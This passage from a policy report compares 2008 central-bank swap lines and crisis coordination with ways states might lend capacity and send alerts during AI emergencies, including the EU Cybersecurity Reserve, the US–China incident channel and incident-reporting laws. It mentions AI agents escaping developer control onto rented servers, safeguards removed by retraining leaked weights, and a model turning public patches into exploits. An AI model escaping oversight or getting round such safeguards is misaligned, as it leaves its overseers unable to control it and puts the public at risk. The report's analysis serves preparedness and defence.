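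| Patches and threat data | Often one per program | Unlimited copies | Immediate, but installation is slow | High for those who run the program | Impossible; for a patch, unnecessary | Low, unless they leak early |
| Expert teams | Many | Very limited | Days | Likely | The people, but not the time | Moderate |
| Evaluation tools | Several | Unlimited copies | Immediate | For diagnosis only | Impossible | Moderate, if the tests leak |

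These ratings are rough, and a different emergency would change some of them. Computing capacity looks most like money because the borrower can return the machines on an agreed date. But the Federal Reserve could create dollars for Switzerland without taking any from Japan, while a chip can do only so much work in an hour. If a country with 100,000 chips lends 10,000 of them for a week, it gives up 1.68 million chip-hours of computing (10,000 chips × 168 hours). It may not want to lend any if its own hospitals are under attack that week.

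Extra computing is also useless to a state that lacks the people or software to use it. In the case of the runaway agents, more chips might help investigators search for copies. But a government mainly needs other governments to get machines on their territory switched off, which is not something they can lend.

A developer can share a restricted model either by handing over the file or by keeping the file and letting the borrower send requests over the internet. Only the second resembles a loan, because the developer can end the borrower's access by closing the account.

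Such help need not be expensive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, cost about $85. If searching a hospital's software for weaknesses costs a similar amount, price will not be the obstacle, but a rush of requests could still exceed the developer's computing capacity.

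The main problem is misuse, because an attacker can search for flaws in the same way as a defender who wants to repair them. A state with a week of access could check its own hospital software, but it could also check programs that other countries use and keep the flaws it finds secret. Criminals could steal the state's password. The state could also save the model's answers and train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. The developer can watch the requests and block suspicious ones, but closing the account afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

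Handing over the file would be much riskier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers in the file) can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further. Even if only one foreign government had the file, a single theft could make it public.

A state that lends a team of experts gets it back, and the team can help with problems nobody foresaw. But there are few such teams, and they need time to learn unfamiliar systems. L24's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment in support of Moldova's cybersecurity* describes a mission in which specialists from eight EU countries looked for weaknesses in Moldovan government systems and kept watch during an election. They began by getting to know the systems, which is easier before a vote with a known date than in the middle of an attack.

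With evaluation tools, a government could find out what a runaway model can do, and so how drastic the response should be. AISI's tools include 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. Copying such tests costs almost nothing. If they leak, though, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores unreliable. Attackers could also use a realistic practice network to rehearse.

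### Why information cannot come back

When the ECB repaid $10 billion, it no longer had the money, whereas a state that sends back a file can keep a copy. The lender can ask the borrower to delete the copy but can't be sure that it has done so, and can't undo what the borrower's engineers have learned about how an attack works.

Collateral is much less useful when a state lends information. The Federal Reserve held the ECB's euros and gave them back when the dollars were returned. A state that lends information can never fully recover it, so there is no point at which it can safely release the collateral. Sharing secrets is in effect a gift with conditions, and the state's main leverage over the recipient is that it can refuse to share more secrets.

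A country that shares a patch still has it, so it has no reason to want the other copies back. Suppose a patch costs $1 million to write and test. The cost is about the same whether one country uses it or fifty do, while lending $10 billion to each of fifty countries takes $500 billion. In the summer of 2008 the ECB had to ration dollars, which encouraged banks to ask for more than they needed. A patch is better than a loan in this respect, because nobody has to ration it, decide who is sound enough to deserve it, or charge a high price to keep the others away.

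The difficulty is timing, because a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test from October 2026. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Because anyone can download GLM-5.3, no developer can stop a criminal from doing the same.

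Secrecy does not fully solve this. Suppose a software maker gives fifty governments a patch one week early to protect their power stations first. If each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With five governments it is about 5%. Lending dollars to Japan did not make it more dangerous to lend them to Switzerland, but each government that receives an unpublished patch adds to the risk for all the others. There is therefore a real case for sharing the patch with a small circle at first and releasing it to everyone soon afterwards.

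Patches also do nothing until somebody installs them. A hospital may have to test a patch with its medical equipment and take machines out of service to install it. A patch can keep runaway agents from breaking into more computers through a particular flaw, but it does not remove the copies already running on rented servers.

### Does AI have a single issuer?

In the software attack, the closest counterpart to the Federal Reserve may be the company that makes the program, because it is often the only party with both the full source code and a way to send an update to every customer.

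Each frontier model has one developer, but other developers have models that are nearly as good, and some give theirs away. How much a state relies on one developer therefore depends partly on how far the free models lag behind that developer's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A publicly available closed model had first reached its score on an index of general ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, but by this measure the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

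In cybersecurity the lag is longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind. A few months earlier, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The two organisations use different tests, so their numbers don't show that the lag has grown again.

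All these comparisons use closed models that were available to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A state in an emergency would want to borrow the strongest restricted model, and the free alternatives are probably further behind that model than behind the public ones.

A developer with the best model has something like a currency issuer's power, but only for months. During that time, the developer and its government can decide who gets access, and in 2026 some countries got it and others did not. A European bank short of dollars in October 2008 could not wait for somebody else to start issuing them, but a state refused a model in June may be able to download an equally good one by Christmas.

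Access to a closed model is most valuable before an emergency starts, unlike the dollars lent in 2008, which were most valuable at the height of the panic. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can download it too. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose a closed model that can find a new class of flaws appears in January, and an open-weight model catches up in July. A state that gets access in February has five months to repair its software before criminals can get an equally good tool, while a state that gets access in August has none.

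### Nuclear accidents and borrowed experts

States already have ways to lend one another expertise. After the Chornobyl nuclear accident of 1986, they agreed on the Assistance Convention, a treaty about helping one another in radiation emergencies. It requires them to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which experts, equipment and materials they could provide. In 2000 the agency's members decided to build an emergency network on this basis, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET).

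Members of the network keep up-to-date lists of the help they can offer, which might include measuring radiation, estimating its consequences or treating patients. A country that wants help contacts the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the country can request help from the agency itself or, through the agency, from other states, and that help can include advice as well as people on site.

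The IAEA's *EPR Insights* describes an exercise in which several countries played the victims of an accident. The centre passed their requests to the other participants, whose authorities worked out whether and how they could help. The centre then drew up an Assistance Action Plan that set out everyone's tasks, and the parties signed it. Under the convention, a state doesn't have to offer help, and one that does can provide it for free or ask the requesting state to cover its costs.

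IAEA's *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* (2020) lists 122 parties to the convention but only 35 states in RANET, even though joining is a way to meet the duty to report what help is available. The centre has organised real assistance missions as well as exercises, so the arrangement has worked in practice. But most parties had not used RANET to say in advance what they would send.

Mutual help of this kind suits emergencies that strike one country at a time. If ten states each keep one expert team, a state that has an accident can call on all ten teams, but when all ten states have emergencies at once, each has only its own. The Federal Reserve could create dollars for 14 central banks at once, but nobody can train new investigators overnight. This is a serious weakness in the case of the software attack, where the same flaw may expose dozens of countries within hours.

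Preparations specifically for AI are less advanced. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025. One heading describes response capacity as existing "on paper only", although the summary does not claim that all participants agreed.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

For computer attacks, the EU has gone further than a list of possible helpers. Its Cyber Solidarity Act created a Cybersecurity Reserve of services from private security companies, some booked in advance. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it. Officials check who owns and controls a company before admitting it, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. The Act covers serious cybersecurity incidents in general, so the Reserve should be available for the software attack whether or not an AI system is behind it.

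The Act sets out the terms in some detail:

- National cybersecurity authorities, the emergency team for EU institutions and approved non-EU countries can ask for help. States can use it only for critical sectors.
- The applicant has to say who is affected, what help it needs and what it has already done itself.
- Applicants inside the EU must get an answer within 48 hours.
- If several requests arrive together, priority depends on the severity of the incident, the importance of the victim, the risk of spread and the applicant's own efforts. An EU member comes before an outsider if their cases are otherwise equal.
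- If nobody needs the services booked in advance, the companies can provide training or exercises instead.
- Within two months of the end of the help, the recipient must report on the results and lessons.

Requiring a government to show what it has done to help itself serves some of the same purpose as collateral in a loan. The government gives the Reserve no security and doesn't have to repay it, so it might otherwise neglect its own defences and rely on the EU's.

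The money comes from the EU budget. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives the contribution as €36 million.

Countries outside the EU can get help only if their agreement with the EU's digital funding programme covers the Reserve, they have prepared adequately for attacks, and helping them fits EU foreign policy. The Council, where the member governments meet, must then authorise the support, for up to a year at a time. It normally has eight weeks to decide after receiving a proposal, so a country that first applies during an attack will probably be too late.

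Moldova has had access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve since July 2025. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Council Implementing Decision authorising support from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for Moldova* (2026) proposed another year of access, partly because attacks on neighbours can spill over into the EU. Ukraine has since gained access too, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*.

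It is hard to tell how much help the Reserve has given. In May 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited so far. ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not disclose the services or the users. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) mentions deployment work with Moldova and says that member states can pay for exercises out of the Reserve. The Act requires reports to national authorities on the Reserve's use at least twice a year, but the public can't judge from any of this how well the Reserve performs in an emergency.

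Its speed and size are easier to assess. In the case Google Cloud described, attackers were already exploiting a flaw about 48 hours after it became public, which is as long as ENISA may take to answer a request. If a response team costs €20,000 a day, the full €36 million would pay for 60 teams for 30 days, or about two for each of the EU's 27 members. That could substantially help a few countries under attack, but it would provide limited help if all 27 needed it at the same time.

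## How financial authorities shared information in 2008, and where they failed to

The second premise is that states can recognise in time that they face the same emergency. If they can't, patches and expert teams help little, because nobody asks for them until the damage has spread. Central banks met regularly and watched the same markets, so in 2007 they were better placed than almost any other public bodies to notice a common problem, yet they took more than a year to agree on what was happening.

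### How central banks kept in touch

Every two months, governors of the main central banks met in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank that central banks own. In *Bankers' Trust*, the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe describes private dinners there where they could disagree freely. Between meetings they talked by phone. Some had known each other for decades, including Ben Bernanke of the Federal Reserve and Mervyn King of the Bank of England, who had shared an office suite as young economists at MIT. Their colleagues Donald Kohn of the Fed and Paul Tucker of the Bank of England discussed acting together while walking to a dinner in South Africa, a few weeks before several central banks announced new measures. The staff who ran the dollar auctions exchanged interest rates and agreed when to publish results.

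Central banks also coordinated what they told the public. In December 2007 the ECB (2007) announced its first swap line as "joint action with the Federal Reserve". The Bank of England and the Bank of Canada announced measures at the same time, and the Japanese and Swedish central banks issued statements of support. But in the Federal Reserve's transcript *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007*, Bernanke told colleagues that any British operations would be unrelated to the American ones, though announcing them together would still show markets that the central banks were talking to each other. A simultaneous announcement is therefore poor evidence that the authorities agree about the problem.

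### What each side could see

The Federal Reserve could see the effects of the dollar shortage in New York, where European banks pushed up the overnight interest rate each morning, but it did not know which of those banks needed dollars most or what collateral they had left. The ECB knew who bid in its auctions but could not directly see the Fed's plans for the American market. These gaps in information lasted throughout the crisis. When a congressman later asked Bernanke which foreign banks had received the dollars, Bernanke said he did not know.

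The swap line helped the Fed get information as well as lend. On the December call William Poole, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked why the ECB needed a line when the euro area already had about $200 billion in reserves. Nathan Sheets, a Fed economist, replied that cooperation would give the Fed more advance information about the ECB's plans and make interest rates easier to control. If the ECB had lent European banks $10 billion from its own account at the Fed, the money would have entered the American banking system and pushed the overnight rate down, and the Fed would have had to withdraw $10 billion at short notice. With a swap line, the Fed knew the amount and the date beforehand.

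### Thirteen months without a shared diagnosis

Edwin Truman, a former official at the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury, divides the crisis into three phases in *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (2019):

- Until August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds, officials hoped that the trouble in American mortgages would pass.
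- From then until Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, most countries responded in their own way.
- From then until June 2009, after almost another month of separate measures, governments and central banks acted together and contained the crisis.

Truman counts only two joint actions in the thirteen months of the middle phase. One was the first swap lines, and the other was an international study of financial regulation, which could help only with future crises.

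This happened even though the authorities were in contact. King recalled that in early September 2007, bank regulators assured the governors in Basel that the market for American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) was too small to bring down major banks. Everyone at the meeting heard this assessment, and it was wrong. More meetings would probably not have corrected it, because the regulators did not know where the losses would fall.

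The disagreement is clearest in interest rates. The Fed cut its rate from 5.25% in September 2007 to 2% by April 2008 because it feared a recession. In June 2008 the BIS favoured higher rates around the world in its annual report, and in July the ECB, worried about inflation, raised its own rate to 4.25%. In March 2008 the ECB's staff expected the euro-area economy to grow by 1.8% in 2009, but by the end of 2008 they expected it to shrink by 0.5%.

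Truman writes with hindsight, and he accepts that some officials, to avoid a panic, may have sounded calmer in public than they were. But the ECB went beyond reassuring talk and raised interest rates, which was a sensible response to inflation but a bad one to a financial crisis.

The same disagreement delayed the swap lines. By September 18, 2007, Bernanke and the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, had discussed holding dollar auctions on both sides of the Atlantic, with a swap line to supply the ECB's dollars. The line opened almost three months later. Some Fed officials had doubts about the auctions, and the ECB would accept a line only as part of a broader operation. In December the ECB still insisted that the Fed hold its domestic auctions too, because it wanted to present the shortage as an American problem. Both sides had known for months that European banks were short of dollars,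 but they had not agreed whose problem it was. In the software attack, a three-day delay over that question could be too long.

### The joint interest rate cut

On October 8, 2008, central banks finally acted on a common view of the economy by cutting interest rates together. Lanman (2008) reported for Bloomberg how they arranged it. On October 2, ECB President Trichet said publicly that the bank was beginning to consider a cut. Fed Chairman Bernanke phoned him and Bank of England Governor King that weekend, and the three kept talking on Monday. At 6 a.m. New York time on Tuesday, the governors of the Japanese and Canadian central banks joined a call to edit a statement that the Fed had drafted. The Fed's policy committee met at 5:30 p.m. and voted unanimously for the cut, and the central banks announced it at 7 the next morning.

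The Fed, the ECB and the central banks of the United Kingdom, Canada and Sweden each cut their main rate by half a percentage point. Switzerland cut its rate by a quarter of a point, and Japan, where rates were already very low, only expressed support. China cut its rate the same day, but Truman writes that it did so separately.

Acting together made it easier for the ECB to cut its rate, which it had raised only three months earlier. Bernanke told his committee that a joint move would help the ECB out of a corner it was "somewhat painted" into. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, the Fed cut first and others followed.

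Once the central banks shared a diagnosis, they took only four days to agree on an interest rate cut. The cut did little to calm markets. By then, Bernanke was describing virtually all markets as either not functioning or under extreme stress, according to Treasury & Risk's *How quantitative easing came to be* (2014).

### Did trust between governors make the lines possible?

Sahasrabuddhe (2022) argues in *This Time It's Personal* that the swap lines depended on personal trust. Nobody could calculate the risks in the middle of the crisis, so governors relied on people they knew. Countries whose governors lacked such ties had to use their own reserves or go to the IMF. She bases this on 20 interviews, including ones with Bernanke, King, Trichet, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India. She compared their accounts with transcripts of Fed meetings,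 and used archives to show that similar friendships had mattered in the 1920s.

The Federal Open Market Committee's transcripts are the better evidence because the speakers did not yet know how things would turn out. On May 9, 2010, for example, three months after the swap lines had closed, Bernanke told the committee that Trichet of the European Central Bank had made a "personal appeal" to reopen them, and that King of the Bank of England and Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan had also called.

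The interviews were held about ten years after the events, nearly all with people from countries that had received a swap line. Several people in Mexico, Iceland and elsewhere declined or did not reply. Sahasrabuddhe argues that central bankers have reason to play down their friendships because the public already resents their power. That is plausible, but people also tend to credit good colleagues when they remember a success.

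The main rival explanation is that the Fed lent where American banks had the most to lose. Sahasrabuddhe accepts that this predicts much of the pattern but points to two exceptions. American banks had more at stake in India than in several countries that received a line, yet the Fed refused India, whose central bank governor was new and came from the finance ministry. New Zealand received a line even though American banks had very little at stake there.

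The cases of India and Iceland can't settle whether trust affected which countries received swap lines. Sheets told the committee that India was less integrated into global finance than the countries chosen, which could explain the refusal without any lack of trust. Iceland's governor had lost his colleagues' confidence, but its banks were also failing, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Although King had known Bernanke for decades, the United Kingdom had no line until September 2008. King had opposed this kind of support in 2007 because of moral hazard.

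A better test would measure trust before anyone asked for help, for instance by counting each governor's calls and meetings with the Fed in 2006. If trust mattered, then among countries with similar exposure, those with closer contacts should have received lines more often or sooner. Another test is whether the same countries get lines after their governors change. In 2008 the Fed opened lines with its five largest partners and nine other central banks. In March 2020 it reopened temporary lines with the same nine, although nearly all the governors were new. This is evidence against friendship as the main reason some countries got a line, though the Fed may have just followed its own precedent.

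Trust probably sped up the talks more than it affected who got the money. Speed would still be a good reason for the officials who would handle an AI incident to know one another beforehand.

### The Lehman weekend

Good relations between central banks helped little when someone else had to make the decision. On Friday, September 12, 2008, Lehman Brothers was about to run out of cash, and American officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. By Sunday only the British bank Barclays remained. Other Wall Street banks were willing to help finance the assets Barclays did not want.

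Lehman's trading partners would stop trading with it on Monday unless somebody guaranteed its trades until its sale to Barclays was complete. JPMorgan Chase had given such a guarantee when it bought Bear Stearns in March. But under British listing rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote to do the same, and that would take weeks. Either the British authorities had to waive the vote, or somebody else had to guarantee the trades in the meantime.

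Each government expected the other to make Lehman's rescue possible. The Americans had a willing British buyer and assumed that its regulator would approve the deal. The British had seen the Fed take on risk to save Bear Stearns and assumed that American public money would be available again. On Friday, Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, told US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson that he was worried about the deal. Paulson took this as ordinary concern and only later saw it as a warning. On Sunday the British refused to waive the shareholder vote, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

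The British and American governments spoke several times that weekend, so they had a way to share information. But they did not ask early enough who would guarantee Lehman's trades, or whether British rules allowed Barclays to do it, even though they had had six months since Bear Stearns to find out. King and Bernanke could not have fixed this between themselves, because neither could waive a British listing rule.

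Truman thinks more intensive talks beforehand might have led to a better outcome, but he doubts saving Lehman would have stopped the crisis. Investors were already pulling their money out of several other large American firms and banks in Belgium, Ireland, Iceland, France and Germany. European officials, who had warned against bailouts, now criticised the Americans for not arranging one. Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, called the decision to let Lehman fail "horrendous".

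### Ireland guarantees its banks

Two weeks later, Ireland made a decision that affected its neighbours without consulting them. *The Guarantee* (2016), part of the report by the Irish parliament's Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, reconstructs the night of the decision mostly from testimony, because nobody took official minutes.

On Monday, September 29, Anglo Irish Bank, a large property lender, was running out of cash. The prime minister, Brian Cowen, met his finance minister, the central bank governor John Hurley and the bank regulator. The regulator said that all the Irish banks were solvent but short of cash. That assessment relied on a hurried review of the banks' own information. The agency that managed the state's debt was much more sceptical, but its officials waited in a nearby room and nobody called them in. Kevin Cardiff, a finance official who favoured nationalising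 Anglo, passed on their view. During the meeting, news arrived that Congress had rejected the American plan to spend $700 billion rescuing banks.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| September 27–28 | Hurley is in touch with Trichet and learns that no euro-wide plan is coming |
| September 29, about 6:30 p.m. | The meeting begins in Dublin |
| September 30, 1:20–1:50 a.m. | Cabinet ministers approve a guarantee by phone |
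| About 6:45 a.m. | The government publishes it |
| 8:45 p.m. | British prime minister Gordon Brown phones Cowen to object |
| October 2 | The Irish parliament completes the necessary law |
| October 12 | Euro-area leaders agree on a common approach |
| October 16 | Trichet asks Ireland to narrow the guarantee |

Ireland's guarantee covered all deposits and most of the bonds of six banks for two years. The Irish Times puts the total at €440 billion, more than twice the country's annual output. Two bankers who had been in the building testified that they went home believing it would cover only four banks.

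Trichet testified that the ECB learned of Ireland's guarantee from the media, and that other governments then called him to ask what was happening. Hurley recalled that a guarantee would have come up in their earlier contacts, but only as one of several broad options. These accounts can both be true if Trichet knew that Ireland was in serious trouble but not what it would announce the next morning.

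Ireland probably had time to warn its partners. Hurley testified that Anglo would have opened on Tuesday in any case, because the central bank had arranged emergency loans. The two largest Irish banks had also agreed to lend it €5 billion each until the weekend, if the government guaranteed repayment. Hurley feared that news of the emergency loans would leak and start a wider panic. Leaks were a real danger, but central banks prepared swap lines and a joint rate cut in secret that autumn.

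Officials also had time to discuss a general guarantee earlier in the year. The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report* notes that they had listed one as an option in January, February and June. Cardiff (2015), in *Opening Statement*, recalls no serious consideration of a broad guarantee in the first half of 2008, so they may have written it down without thinking through its effects on other countries.

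The effect on those countries was easy to foresee. A company with €1 million in a British-owned bank in Dublin could make its money safer by moving it to an Irish-owned bank across the street. Cardiff testified that new deposits began arriving immediately. According to a note of the phone call published by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis (2016), Brown told Cowen that the guarantee was illegal and would hurt British-owned and other foreign banks in Ireland. He wanted Cowen to extend it to them. Cowen said the law would allow for this but made no promise.

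The Irish had complaints too. According to notes for Cowen's conversations with other leaders, Britain had protected Northern Rock, a British bank that also took deposits in Ireland, and the collapse of Bradford and Bingley had made life harder for Irish banks with similar assets. Both governments had acted to protect their own banks and had caused trouble for each other.

Other countries were also announcing guarantees and rescues. Euro-area leaders failed to agree on a common policy on October 4 and reached agreement on October 12, but each country still had to pay for its own banks. Truman argues that this left weak banks and weak governments dependent on each other and contributed to the euro area's debt crisis in 2010. Ireland, one of the worst cases, nationalised Anglo in January 2009, eventually put about €64 billion into its banks, and needed a rescue loan itself in late 2010.

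On October 16, Trichet made the fairly modest request that Ireland exclude loans of up to three months between banks from its guarantee, because guaranteeing them in one country could distort lending across the euro area. The Irish Times' *Irish bank guarantee, included short-term interbank deposits, despite ECB request* reports that Ireland kept them in. Depositors and lenders had already relied on the promise for two weeks, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, thought changing it might destabilise the banks again.

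## Warning other states of an AI incident

In 2008 the authorities disagreed about what was wrong, but anyone with a trading screen could see the foreign exchange basis climbing. The basis did not show which banks were in trouble or who should help them, but everyone saw the same number at the same time. AI incidents have no comparable shared indicator. A government learns of an incident when somebody notices something odd, works out that it matters and passes it on, and any of these steps can fail.

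### What each party can see

A developer that runs a closed model on its own machines can monitor how people use it. The developer may notice that someone has copied the model's weights, that a customer is getting help with a chemical weapon, or that an agent is no longer under the developer's control. But it usually can't see the harm that follows, which may happen in another country.

A victim, by contrast, sees the damage but may not know which model caused it. Hugging Face, for example, reported the July break-in five days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

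In the three test cases, the knowledge would be divided roughly like this:

| Emergency | Who could see the cause | Who could see the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | The developer, if the criminals use its closed model; only the criminals, if they run an open-weight model themselves | Each victim, on its own network |
| Runaway agents | The developer, at the start | Companies that rent out servers, and anyone the agents attack |
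| Funding run | Banks, funds and the suppliers of their AI systems | Central banks and traders, through market prices |

The funding run is the easiest to detect because it would move the same prices as in 2008, though observers could not tell from those prices that AI systems had caused it.

The software attack is harder, because the harm may be spread too thinly for any one country to notice. Suppose attackers use one flaw to break into 60 hospitals overnight, two in each of 30 countries. Two break-ins in a night might be normal for a country, so only someone who combines the 30 countries' reports can see that this is one attack.

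Some influence campaigns leave no trace with any developer, so an alert system that relies on developers alone would miss them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, describe state-run campaigns that came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism.

### The US–China incident channel

An alert channel is a fixed route for one government to warn another of an incident. The most useful one would connect the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest closed and open-weight models.

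The US and China tried this in May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva to talk about AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the American team consisted of technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to the channel's staffing.

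The second attempt began on September 20, 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

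By the end of that week, when President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington, both governments had agreed to the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council published an almost identical sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications too.

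The channel was still only a plan on November 10, when Bessent spoke about it in New York, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed what the public statements left open:

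- **Threshold:** which incidents a government has to report.
- **Staffing:** who sends and receives the warnings.
- **Duties after an alert:** what either side has to do next.

The two announcements also set no time limit for a reply. These gaps would matter in the first hour of an emergency. Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese power company at 2 a.m. Beijing time, and the developer notices and tells Washington. If nobody has decided who answers the phone in Beijing at that hour, Chinese engineers may spend the night treating an accident as an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, fears this kind of misreading because the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice or how to respond.

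It is unclear whether the November talks took place, and neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue met or that the incident channel works. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. On November 24, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

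Giving the AI dialogue to trade negotiators may also cause trouble. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, described the September conversation between He and Bessent as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. Senior officials with direct access to their presidents can get a channel approved quickly, which the Geneva teams did not manage. But if the trade talks collapse over tariffs, the AI dialogue could collapse with them. Tariff negotiators would also not be the ones to recognise a runaway agent.

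The two governments also disagree about who else should take part, and for now a warning sent from Washington to Beijing need not reach anyone else. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

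### The Paris declaration

A wider group of countries made a weaker promise in Paris on November 9, 2026. The third of their three commitments concerns "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The Government of the Netherlands published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

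The signatories call deploying rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks". They also "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements". The aims are to agree on how to classify incidents and to share "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor ...". Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

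The mention of precursor signals is useful because it covers warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. But recognising the value of something is much weaker than agreeing to do it, and the passage sets no threshold or deadline and names no office to call. The signatories made a firmer promise about whistleblowers. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for employees to report systemic risks, which could help a government learn of an incident that a company would rather hide.

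The list of signatories has changed. The Next Web's early report on the signing counted six countries and ten companies, while the list that the Dutch government published on November 10 has nine of each:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

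Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris, so no government belongs to both the Paris group and the US–China channel. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign either. If OpenAI's agents escaped onto servers in Finland, the Finnish government could remind OpenAI of what it signed in Paris, but the US government has made no such promise to Finland.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

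Two laws go further and require developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

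| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
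| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

In the EU the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and in California when it discovers the incident.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. Gomez and colleagues find that some are too vague to apply quickly. One of the AI Act's triggers for reporting is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could apply it, somebody would have to list those laws, decide what breaks each one, and work out what a breach would look like in the developer's data.

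California's law has the opposite fault. It relies partly on precise but very high thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would meet neither.

The EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies, called DORA, are more practical because a bank can check most of their thresholds in an afternoon. These moderate thresholds include whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches two or more EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. DORA also makes companies count related incidents with the same cause together, which neither AI law does.

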